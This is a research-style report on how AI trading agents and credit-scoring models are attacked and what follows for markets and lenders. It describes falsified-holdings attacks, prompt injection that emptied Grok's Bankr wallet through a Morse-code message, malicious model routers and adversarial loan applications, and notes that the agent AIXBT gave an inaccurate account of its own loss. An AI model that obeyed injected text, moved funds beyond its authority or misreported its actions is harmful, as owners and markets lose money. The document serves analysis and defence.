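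In one attack, the researchers added forged trades to the file where the agent stored its positions. The first agent's return fell from 7.8% to 1.9%, and the second's from 1.0% to −0.2%. In another attack, they left the true trading record intact but falsified the holdings shown to the agent. The first agent was always shown that it owned none of a particular stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose to 9.8%, and an owner who checked only the return would not have noticed that its largest holding had grown from an average of 26% of the portfolio to 44%.

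The second agent kept selling because its account always showed that it still owned shares. Suppose it owns 10 shares, its target is zero, and the account always shows 10. It correctly sells 10 on the first day, then sells another 10 every day. After 20 days it has sold 190 shares that it never owned, and it loses money whenever the price rises. In the simulation, the agent's positions averaged about 6.5 times its capital, and its $5,000 shrank to $1,929. A real broker would normally have demanded more money or closed the positions long before that.

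An agent can also lose track of its holdings by itself. After a false price crash and recovery, one agent sold everything but the next day still counted nine Apple shares among its holdings. Ordinary software could catch both problems by comparing the agent's figures with the broker's record before each order. This check would have exposed the error in the falsified-holdings test at once. It adds almost no delay, but it fails if the attacker also controls the connection to the broker.

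### Final authority and the cost of checking

Anyone who can get text into the system's sources can try false news or posts, although a campaign like the one against Apple also has to supply a large share of what the analyst reads. Changing an agent's instructions, stored memory or account data requires access to the system itself, and an intruder has already gained such access to at least one live cryptocurrency agent. An analyst could also copy an instruction from a public post into its report and so pass it to the risk manager. If this worked, an outsider would gain some of an insider's power, but neither Na and colleagues nor Sua and colleagues tested it.

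The risk manager in Na and colleagues' system was both the last safety check and the final decision-maker, so one attack compromised both roles. Adding more risk agents may not solve this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the risk team in TradingAgents can act only through discussion with other models. Text that misleads one model may therefore mislead the rest.

A position cap enforced in ordinary code, as in the previous section, would limit even a corrupted risk manager. If the code let a $100,000 account change its position by only $10,000 a day, the risk manager could not invest everything at once. It could still do so over ten days, so the firm would also need a person to review repeated orders in the same direction. The firm would still need independent confirmation to catch the false story, and an aggregator reading the same feed can't provide that.

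Extra agents also take time. If each model call takes 10 seconds and the analysts work in parallel, a single agent decides in 10 seconds, the aggregator team in 30, and a debate with two rounds of discussion in 40. The delay hardly matters for a system that trades once a day, but for one that trades on breaking news, it adds to the cost of waiting when a report is true.

The code could also let the risk manager shrink or block a trade but not create or reverse one. To force a purchase, an attacker would then have to corrupt an earlier agent too. This restriction would add little delay, but a corrupted risk manager could still block a sale that the firm urgently needed, and an uncorrupted one could no longer sell a dangerous holding on its own.

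## Known cases of tampering and their cost

The best-documented case of tampering with live trading models happened inside Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that uses models to forecast the prices of shares and other assets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that one of the firm's developers, Jian Wu, secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. It says Wu had told the firm that the models' forecasts were unique, but after his changes they largely repeated those of other Two Sigma models.

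A copied forecast can do harm even if it is accurate, because the firm counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a firm averages ten models, and one predicts that a stock will rise by 1% while the other nine predict no change. The average is 0.1%. If someone secretly makes a second model copy the first, the average becomes 0.2%, and a firm that trades in proportion to the forecast buys twice as much. According to the SEC, Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended.

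According to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Wu changed the parameters of Two Sigma's models after the firm had approved and released them, so the models traded on settings the approval process had not examined. Prosecutors say he also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, collected about $23 million in inflated year-end pay, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm found out. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. He was a fugitive in September 2025, when prosecutors announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. These are allegations, and ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that Wu blamed the firm's weak controls in a court filing.

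The SEC estimates that the tampering cost certain clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that other funds, mainly those for the firm's executives and employees, had made about $450 million more than they otherwise would have. If both figures are right, the tampering made money overall, so anyone watching only the firm's total profit would have seen nothing wrong. Simulated attacks on trading agents had similarly mixed effects on returns.

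Two Sigma also paid a $90 million penalty in January 2025, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC, employees had recognised weaknesses in the models' protection by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023.

The Wu case is the closest documented match to a compromised trading model. Someone deliberately altered the predictions of live models without authorization, the firm traded on the results, and a regulator quantified the clients' losses. But the case is weak evidence on whether outsiders can do the same with misleading orders or false news, since Wu could change the parameters directly. His alleged aim was higher pay, and the clients' losses were a side effect. An insider who wanted to profit by trading against the firm could have used the same access to do more damage. The flash crash of 2010, Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012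 and the Associated Press hoax of 2013 involved larger sums, but none is known to have involved tampering with a machine-learning model.

### Live agents that sent money away

Most other public cases involve AI agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. This may be partly because anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, whereas a fund's trades are private.

| Date | Wallet | Reported loss | How the money left |
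|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AIXBT, a trading agent | 55.5 ether, worth $100,000 to $106,200 | An intruder queued instructions on the agent's control panel |
| February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent | Tokens worth $441,000 | The agent misread a request for a small donation |
| 4 May 2026 | Grok, xAI's chatbot | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back | A trading bot obeyed text that Grok had repeated |
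| 19 May 2026 | 14 wallets at Bankr, a trading service | Total unconfirmed | Disputed |

Na and colleagues cite the AIXBT theft as a case of adversarial inputs steering an agent into paying an attacker, but other accounts suggest it was mainly an ordinary break-in. The agent's maintainer said that an intruder had broken into a dashboard and that nobody had tricked the agent. The maintainer had a reason to defend the product, but the AI Incident Database also reports that the intruder queued two fraudulent prompts through the dashboard. Any software that follows its operator's orders would have paid an intruder who could give those orders. The agent posted that it "got baited" into sending the money, according to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is only more generated text, and this one also gave the wrong amount,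 30 ether.

Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading bot created by an OpenAI employee, lost its entire holding of one token without a break-in. It sent the tokens after a social media user asked for a small donation, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor treats this as a malfunction, and Na and colleagues also list it separately from the attacks. The holding was worth $441,000 at the market price, but selling so much of a thinly traded token at once would probably have brought in far less.

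The theft from Grok's wallet is the clearest case of an attacker using text to trick a live agent. Bankr carries out trades that people request in plain English on the social network X, and it automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and repeated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, which treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. A membership token, reportedly a gift from the attacker, had already expanded the wallet's transfer permissions. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives the lower estimate of the loss.

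Grok decoded a message, and the Bankr bot acted on it because it was set up to take instructions from Grok's account. The mistake was to treat anything Grok wrote in public as permission to spend. An earlier version of Bankr's software had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers had not carried the block over to the new version, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. They restored it after the theft. The case is good evidence that prompt injection can empty a wallet, but it doesn't show that false news can make an agent buy the wrong stock, because neither program was judging an investment.

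The cause of the second Bankr theft is less certain. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* quotes the founder of the security firm SlowMist, who blamed prompt injection and the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. One victim saw no sign of anyone else logging in to his account and suspected that the thief had obtained the private keys, the codes that control a wallet. Bankr warned customers to check their devices for malware and promised to repay them. SlowMist's founder linked the attacker to three wallets holding $440,000. Even if all of that was stolen, the four losses come to about $1.2 million before repayments, less than 1% of the harm to Two Sigma's clients.

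Researchers have also caught tampering between an agent and its language model. Many developers send their agents' requests through a router, a service that passes them on to one of several models and returns the answers. Frances reports in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* that a University of California team tested 428 routers and found that nine inserted malicious code into the instructions agents use to operate other software. Eight of the nine were among the 400 free services tested. One router took ether from a researcher's wallet. These routers were already operating, so such attacks exist outside the laboratory, but the test does not show how much they have taken from ordinary users.

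### Manipulated lending decisions

Lenders often lose money to false applications, but most of this fraud is not an attack on a model. One test is whether the trick would also have fooled a person who saw the same documents, as a forged payslip would. Repeatedly changing an application until its score passes works only because the scoring rule is fixed and gives the same answer each time. The loan officers studied by Berg and colleagues did this, and theirs is still the best-documented case of manipulating a lending model's inputs.

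Borrowers have also paid to improve their credit scores, a way of manipulating the scoring model that doesn't require computing an adversarial example. In the 2000s, American companies sold people a place as an "authorised user" on a stranger's well-managed credit card. The card's history appeared on the buyer's credit report and could raise their score, although the buyer had repaid nothing. In 2007 FICO, which produces the most widely used American scores, said its next version would ignore authorised-user accounts. It later decided to keep counting them because many authorised users are genuine family members, but with changes meant to limit the benefit of paid arrangements.

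FINOS, an industry group for open-source software in finance, warns that fraudsters could feed misleading information to credit models that keep learning from new data. There seems to be no public case of an outsider poisoning a lender's model, or of an applicant using a surrogate model to prepare a false application.

### The claim about March 2025

A much larger attack may have taken place in March 2025, according to *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, published in June 2026 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Several Western financial institutions reportedly detected unusual algorithmic trading that suggested "poisoning" attacks. These had supposedly altered data inputs and market signals, distorted models' predictions and created small opportunities for profit. The article names no institutions or sources and says the details remain confidential.

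The only other public report of the episode seems to be a machine-written summary of the article. *Brian Daly Authors Bloomberg Law Article on AI "Data Poisoning" Risks* (2025), which the law firm Akin published that same month, describes poisoning as a risk that asset managers should consider but mentions no attack.

The claim is also hard to assess because it uses "poisoning", which usually means corrupting training data, for altered inputs, and a firm would look for the two in different places. Unusual trading is weak evidence of either, since American share prices fell sharply that month amid uncertainty over tariffs, which would be enough to make many algorithms behave oddly. To identify an attack, a firm would need more specific evidence, such as a price in its own feed that differed from the exchange's record. Even purpose-built detectors proved unreliable in the tests by Nehemya and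 colleagues, so it would be surprising if several firms had recognised such an attack from its effects. The claim could still be true, but it shouldn't count as a known case without a named firm, a document or a second source.

Supervisors have been more cautious. In 2025 the EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told Euronews that AI bots manipulating markets were "a realistic concern", but it had no "specific information or statistics to suggest that this is already happening", according to UNN's *Manipulation in financial markets*. This doesn't directly contradict the Atlantic Council. ESMA was asked about bots that manipulate markets, not attacks on other firms' models, and banks outside the EU would have had no duty to tell it about an incident. In the same report, Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, said that even basic data on the use of AI in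 trading were missing. A regulator might therefore have no statistics even if attacks were common.

More recent warnings are stronger but still concern what could happen. In *كيف أصبح الذكاء الاصطناعي أكبر تهديد للقطاع المالي العالمي؟* (December 2026), Arnold quoted the head of the International Monetary Fund as saying that AI's consequences for financial stability could be extremely serious. He also reported the Bank of England's concern that AI might help break the encryption that protects payments. Arnold himself warned that swarms of AI systems could manipulate markets in the near future. In his account, neither institution reported an attack that had misled a trading or credit model.

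### Why so few cases are public

Firms have good reasons to stay silent about tampering. A fund that admits somebody misled its model could lose clients and show other attackers what works. American listed companies must disclose serious cyber incidents, but most hedge funds are not listed. In August 2026, attackers tried to get into the systems of several large funds by imitating voices on the phone. The Straits Times' *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* attributes this to people who asked not to be named. Point72 and Citadel declined to comment, while Two Sigma said it had stopped the attempt. In March 2026, Finra, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, opened a portal where firms can share such information privately, so supervisors may know of cases that the public doesn't.

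A firm may also fail to notice an attack. Suppose a strategy earns an average of 0.02% a day, but its daily result typically varies by 0.5% either way. An attack that costs 0.02% a day removes the entire profit. After n days, the uncertainty in the average is 0.5% ÷ √n. The loss reaches twice that uncertainty, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after (2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02)² = 2,500 days, or about ten years of trading. A firm that compared its data feeds or checked its models for unauthorised changes might find the attack within a day. The harm to Two Sigma's clients, spread over nearly two years, was only about 0.2% of the $75 billion the firm managed in 2026.

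Criminals may also have little need to attack models. According to Arnold, a forged message and a deepfake phone call in February 2026 persuaded the head of wealth management at Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, to transfer €95 million. The bank recovered about two-thirds, but the thieves kept roughly €32 million without having to predict a price or hold a position. Other criminals exploit interest in AI trading without attacking any AI. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installs malware. The malware replaces the victim's browser wallets with fake copies and sends the wallet passwords to the attackers.

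Statistics on financial crime reflect these cheaper methods, but they might miss attacks on models. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI, deepfakes, and supply chain compromise are rewriting the financial sector* (2026) reports that data breaches made up roughly 64% of incidents at financial institutions in 2025 and ransomware the other 36%. An attack that misled a model without stealing data or demanding a ransom would fit neither category.

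The more likely an attack is to become public, the more strongly the lack of known cases suggests that attacks are rare. If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, ten attacks would all stay secret about 60% of the time, but a hundred would all stay secret less than 1% of the time. The lack of known cases would then be good evidence that there haven't been hundreds of attacks, but almost no evidence that there haven't been a handful. If the chance were only 1%, even a hundred attacks would all stay secret 37% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, and it is probably lower for a small distortion of a fund's forecasts than for an emptied wallet on a public blockchain.

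## How forced trades move prices and drain liquidity

None of the cases in the previous section disturbed a whole market. For a misled model to do that, its orders would first have to push the price down. Other traders or programs would then have to sell too, the firms that normally buy from them would have to pull back, and the falling price would have to force investors who bought with borrowed money to sell. Simulations and past accidents have tested most of these steps separately, but no known attack on a model has caused all of them.

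### From an order to a price change

A large order uses up the best offers in the order book, and other traders then adjust their own prices in case the buyer or seller knows something they don't. The simplest formula for the combined effect comes from a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold)

Here λ, or Kyle's lambda, is the price change per share. If λ is $0.0004, someone who sells 300 shares of a $100 stock lowers its price by 12 cents. But by the same formula, a thousand people doing this would lower the price by $120, which is impossible. For large orders, price impact usually follows something closer to a square-root law:

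price change in % ≈ typical daily price change in % × √(size of order ÷ normal daily volume)

An order four times as large therefore moves the price only about twice as far. The law describes large orders that traders split and spread over hours or days, so it probably understates the effect of a crowd that trades within minutes.

### How much misled agents could trade

In Wang and Saxena's backtest, false news made one agent place an order of about $16,000, roughly 80% of the $20,000 it could spend, including borrowed money. N agents with identical accounts and reactions would place orders worth about N × $16,000 in total. The table compares these orders with two invented stocks. The large stock trades $10 billion a day, like some of the biggest American companies, and its price typically moves 1.5% a day. The small stock trades $10 million a day, and its price typically moves 4%.

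| Misled agents | Forced trades | Share of large stock's daily volume | Large stock's price change | Share of small stock's daily volume | Small stock's price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $16 million | 0.16% | 0.06% | 160% | 5% |
| 100,000 | $1.6 billion | 16% | 0.6% | 160 days' volume | Formula no longer applies |
| 1 million | $16 billion | 160% | 1.9% | 1,600 days' volume | Formula no longer applies |

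Even 100,000 agents would move the large stock less than it moves on an ordinary day if they spread out their orders. If all the orders arrived within four minutes, they would total about 16 times the stock's normal volume for that period, and the price could move much further.

These assumptions are generous. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, which is far short of a million. Many may have much less than $20,000 to spend, and they don't all follow the same stock.

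False good news can draw in more agents than false bad news, because any agent with money can buy a stock, but an agent can sell only shares it owns unless its broker lets it sell borrowed ones. If one agent in a hundred owns the stock, only 1,000 out of 100,000 agents can sell it without borrowing.

Wang and Saxena measured a single account trading at recorded prices, so its orders could not move those prices. They estimate that price impact would cost an agent $5 to $20 per forced trade in a thinly traded stock, and N agents about N × $10 in total. They say the total would grow faster than N if the orders arrived within a few seconds of each other, because each agent would also pay for the price changes the others caused.

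### A simulated crowd

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* measures price impact in a simulated market for one stock worth $100. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the stock is underpriced. The price impact, λ, starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the price becomes volatile.

Suppose someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The value traders buy at that pace once the price has fallen by $2.50 (200 ÷ 80), and in the simulation it fell by 2.6%. By the same calculation, selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second, lowers the price by $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%. So in this market, how far the price falls depends mainly on how fast people sell.

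Trading agents misled by a false report sell quickly. Each simulated agent owned 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and copied the recorded decisions of a language model. The table shows how often a false report of a regulator's investigation lowered the price by at least 5% when the agents copied DeepSeek V4 Flash. The results were similar when they copied two other models.

| Agents | Runs in which the price fell at least 5% |
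|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

With 400 agents, the price fell by 9.6% on average. The agents sold about 112,000 shares within four minutes, which should have lowered the price by only about $5.80 if they had sold at an even pace. The rest of the fall probably came from orders arriving in clumps and from the rise in λ.

The agents also deepened price falls they had not started. A large seller alone would have lowered the price by 9.2%, but 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sold after a falling price had put it at a loss. Agents that copied GPT-5.6 Luna did not deepen the fall, because Luna never sold because of price alone. Whether other systems react to a falling price therefore depends on which models they use.

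Timing also matters. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a 5% fall in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. The number of agents needed grew in proportion to the depth of the market, up to the tenfold increase tested. If this continued, causing the same fall in a stock 100 times deeper would take about 30,000 agents, or a fifth of Robinhood's agent accounts, each owning $30,000 of that one stock.

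The simulation can't show how long a real fall would last. Its value traders always know that the stock is worth $100 and never run out of money, so the price has to recover.

### How buyers disappeared on 6 May 2010

Liquidity is the ability to trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Market makers supply much of it, but they hold small positions and can cancel their orders at any moment. The best-documented case of liquidity vanishing is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length.

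At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Press reports widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney (2010). The seller set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

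Under a rule like this, a program's own sales can lead it to sell more. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts among themselves and double the volume, the program sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy. For 14 seconds at about 2:45 pm, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second) exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Standing orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. One official lesson, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), is that high trading volume does not reliably indicate liquidity.

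The futures fell by 5.1% in about 13 minutes. After the exchange paused trading for five seconds, they rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered customers' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

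CME Group, which runs the exchange, counted 1.08 million contracts traded between 2:30 and 3:00. The seller's whole program would have been only 7% of that volume, and it had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. Volume can rise while buyers leave, so comparing forced trades with normal volume, as the first table does, can make a market look safer than it is.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders often took the last buy orders at a price just before it fell, leaving slower traders and market makers with worse prices.

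In 2015, American authorities charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing the same futures, and they said his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. But the official report had not mentioned him, and by the authorities' account he had switched off his order-placing program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and two co-authors later argued that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, had already said in *Crash Cart* in 2010 that there was no single culprit.

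Of the suggested causes of the crash, Sarao's spoofing most resembles an attack on a trading model, because it added misleading orders to the data that other programs used. If the spoofing had little effect, the crash is evidence that a large genuine sale can drive buyers away, but not that an attacker can do so with fake orders.

### A false report and a faulty server

The Associated Press hoax of 23 April 2013 more closely resembles the attacks on news-reading agents. Hackers took over the news agency's Twitter account and reported two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by 0.93%. Reuters multiplied this by the index's total value of about $14.6 trillion to get the well-known figure of $136.5 billion, according to International Business Times. This figure is the fall in the market value of all the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold. The index soon recovered and ended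 the day up 1.04%, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013).

The hoax shows that one false message can move a very large market for a few minutes, but it is unclear how much of the selling came from programs that had read the message. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate. The evidence that market makers withdrew is only anecdotal, such as a comment quoted by Carrier Management (2013) that high-frequency traders cancel their orders over "even one little tweet".

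The false report was also easy to disprove. It never appeared on the agency's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, and the White House could deny it at once. A lie about a small company can do more damage before anyone answers it. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion, more than half, in 16 minutes.

A trading program can malfunction without an attacker, as one did at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that ran Knight's order system. On 1 August 2012, a setting in the new software activated old code on that server. The old code no longer counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

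Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Its trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Knight lost more than $460 million, and a group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, according to Finextra.

The wider market was largely unharmed, partly because Knight's trades went in both directions. It had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so its net purchase was only about $350 million. Other brokers could also take over Knight's customers, and its counterparties' gains offset much of its loss. A false report that misled many agents would be more likely to make them all trade in the same direction.

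### Margin calls

Traders who borrow can prolong a temporary fall in prices. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan. The lender requires the fund's equity (the shares' value minus the loan) to be at least 15% of the shares' value.

If the price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund still has $15 million of its own, or 15.8%, so nothing happens. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $90 million and the fund has $10 million of its own, or 11%. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or other assets as security. If the fund has neither, it has to sell about $23 million of shares to get back to 15%. If that sale lowers the price by another 3%, the fund has to sell $11 million more.

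One fund's sales may be too small to matter. But if many funds own the same shares and have borrowed as much as that fund, each one's sales can trigger margin calls for the others. The sales continue until someone without debts is willing to buy enough, or until the funds have repaid enough of their loans.

The misled agents are unlikely to start this process. Suppose one of Wang and Saxena's agents uses its $10,000 and a $6,000 loan to buy $16,000 of shares. If its broker requires equity worth 25% of the shares, a common minimum in the US, the shares would have to lose half their value before a margin call. To start it, the agents' trades would have to move the price far enough to affect holders with larger debts.

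*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests stop-loss orders but not margin calls. Both trigger sales when the price falls. When every agent had a stop-loss order set at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks led the price to fall by more than half, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Real investors set their limits at different levels, which would slow the chain of sales, but margin calls can force even people who would rather wait to sell.

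The British government-bond crisis of September 2022 is a better test of this link than the crash of 2010 and the two later episodes, which reversed or ended too quickly. Pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their bond holdings, and as prices fell over several days, margin calls forced them to sell bonds, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. A government budget set off the first fall in prices, but the forced selling would have followed in the same way if a misled model had caused it.

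### When a price fall becomes systemic

A false price does more harm if it lasts until someone uses it to calculate payments. Futures traders settle their gains and losses through a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. It can demand money during the day, but its main calculation normally uses a price from near the end of trading.

In 2010, 10,000 E-mini futures were worth about $547 million. The 5.1% fall would have cost a trader who had bought that many about $28 million in cash if it had lasted until the exchange next calculated gains and losses. Because the price rebounded that afternoon, the trader did not have to pay for the part of the fall that had reversed.

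Wang and Saxena point out that a false report late in the day could distort the closing prices used to value funds and settle derivatives. A trader who could not meet the resulting demand for payment might default. The firm that handled the trader's account would then have to pay the clearing house. If that firm also failed, the clearing house could draw on money from its other members, including those that had never traded on the false price.

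Cecchetti and colleagues list five usual sources of systemic risk in finance: leverage (investing with borrowed money), common exposures, links between firms, firms whose services nobody else can provide, and liquidity mismatches, such as a fund that lets investors withdraw daily but owns assets it can't sell quickly. They add that AI could speed up reactions and make a downward spiral harder to stop. The same attack would do more damage in a market that already had these weaknesses.

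There is good reason to doubt that an attack would get that far. Anyone who recognises a false price can make money by correcting it. A trader who bought the S&P 500 at its lowest point during the Associated Press hoax could have earned nearly 1% within minutes. In the simulation, 200 agents caused a 5% fall in 93% of runs, but in none when the value traders had twice the buying power. Even then, 400 agents caused a 5% fall in every run. Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes probably do little harm to the market's ability to allocate money and risk.

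But such traders need to know that the price is wrong and have money available at that moment. In 2010, according to the official report, prices may have moved too fast for long-term investors and traders who compare markets to supply enough buy orders. Buying at the lowest prices also carried an unusual risk, because the exchanges later cancelled trades made 60% or more away from earlier prices. Someone who had bought shares at such a price and quickly resold them at a normal one could lose the purchase but still owe the shares. If the false report concerns a company's accounts, it may take days to find out whether the shares are cheap.

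An attacker seeking profit does not need the price to stay low, and would do better to cash out before others correct it. Someone who sold borrowed shares before publishing a false report could buy them back from the misled agents a few minutes later. In the simulation with 400 agents, the price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings because the agents had sold near the bottom.

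## How mis-scored loans become losses for lenders and investors

A mis-scored loan usually costs the lender nothing for months, whereas a false news story can move a share price within minutes. The borrower makes the first few payments, and the loan looks like any other until the payments stop. By then the lender may have made thousands more loans with the same error, or sold them to investors.

The expected loss of $240 on the loan in the first section comes from the formula

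expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

where LGD (loss given default) is the share of the debt lost in a default, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed.

### One portfolio

Suppose a lender has 100,000 such loans, worth $1 billion, each priced at 11.4% for one year. It plans to earn $200 on each, or $20 million. But an attack has pushed 1,000 bad applicants past the cut-off, so 1% of the loans have a false PD of 4%. The cost depends on those applicants' true PD.

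| True PD | LGD | Extra loss per loan | Extra loss on 1,000 loans | Share of all loans that would wipe out the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 60% | $240 | $0.24 million | 83% |
| 20% | 60% | $960 | $0.96 million | 21% |
| 50% | 60% | $2,760 | $2.76 million | 7.2% |
| 100% | 100% | $9,760 | $9.76 million | 2.0% |

At a 20% probability of default (PD), the lender would have to charge 21% interest to earn its usual profit. At 11.4%, it undercharges each borrower by $960, the extra loss shown in the table. The last row describes people who never intend to repay. An attack that makes the smallest possible change to an application mostly helps people who were already close to the cut-off, and they cause the smallest losses.

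### How long the error stays hidden

Lenders commonly count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so even if 1,000 borrowers never paid, their defaults would take at least three months to appear in the lender's figures. They would then be obvious, because the lender expects only about 333 defaults a month.

Borrowers with a true PD of 20% are much harder to notice. They raise the year's expected defaults from 4,000 to 4,160, an increase of about 13 a month. Chance alone moves the monthly figure by about 18 either way, so the total excess takes seven or eight months to reach twice the chance variation. The three-month wait brings this to ten or eleven months, nearly the whole life of the loans. If the default rate normally moves between 3.5% and 4.5% with the economy, 4.16% won't look unusual even then.

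The lender would find the problem sooner if it compared groups of loans. Suppose all 1,000 came from one broker, who also sent 1,000 honest applications. That broker's loans would default at a rate of 12% instead of 4%, which would stand out in the first month of defaults.

### Are models easier to fool in a weak economy?

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, argues that attacks do about twice as much damage to credit models when the economy is under stress. Baviskar sorted Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next month. The calm group had 166,027 loans from times when the VIX was below 15, and the stressed group had 100,976 from times when it was above 20. Baviskar left out the rest, trained a separate tree ensemble on each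 group, and attacked 2,000 test loans from each with ten steps of PGD. The table gives the results before and after the attack.

| Measure | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.000 → 0.955 | 1.000 → 0.912 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% → 59.4% | 99.7% → 61.6% |
| "Expected loss" per loan | $157 → $491 | $162 → $482 |
| Defaulters missed at the middle threshold | 0.9% → 2.3% | 1.6% → 5.8% |

The claim that the attack does twice as much damage in the stressed group is based on AUC, which fell by 0.088 in that group and 0.045 in the calm one. But accuracy and monetary results showed slightly more damage in the calm group. At one threshold, the attack caused the stressed model to miss more additional defaulters, but only about 15 compared with 5, and at the two other thresholds the groups were nearly equal. Those thresholds are also doubtful. One supposedly flags the riskiest 10% of loans. Since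 17.4% of the calm loans defaulted, it would have to miss at least 42% of defaulters, yet the reported miss rate before the attack is 2.9%.

Baviskar calculated the dollar figures from the model's predicted default probabilities, so the rise from $157 to $491 reflects higher predictions under attack, not actual defaults or losses. An attack that got bad borrowers approved would normally lower this figure.

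A perfect AUC before the attack is another warning sign, because Simonetto and colleagues' models reached only about 0.72 on Lending Club loans. The data probably included fields recorded after the loan was made, such as later payments, which an applicant could not falsify. The attack estimated each field's effect by changing it by 0.0001. A change that small seldom crosses a tree's threshold, so most of these estimates would be zero. The damage may therefore depend on where each model's thresholds fell.

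Even if done perfectly, this experiment would reveal little about recessions, because the United States had none in 2014 or 2015. The VIX can jump while employment and incomes keep growing. The experiment also used only one model per group, trained on different amounts of data, so the gap could be an ordinary difference between two models. A better test would attack the same model with realistic applications from before and during a recession, and repeat the training many times to see how much the results vary by chance.

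A recession can increase the losses from mis-scored loans even if the model is no easier to fool than before. Suppose a downturn raises the mis-scored borrowers' probability of default (PD) from 20% to 40% and the loss given default (LGD) from 60% to 75%. The expected loss on each $10,000 loan then rises from $1,200 to $3,000.

### When good borrowers are refused

Baviskar's attack mostly caused the opposite mistake. The calm model got 812 of its 2,000 test loans wrong, but only 348 of the borrowers had defaulted. So the model wrongly predicted default for at least 464 borrowers, or 28% of those who had not defaulted.

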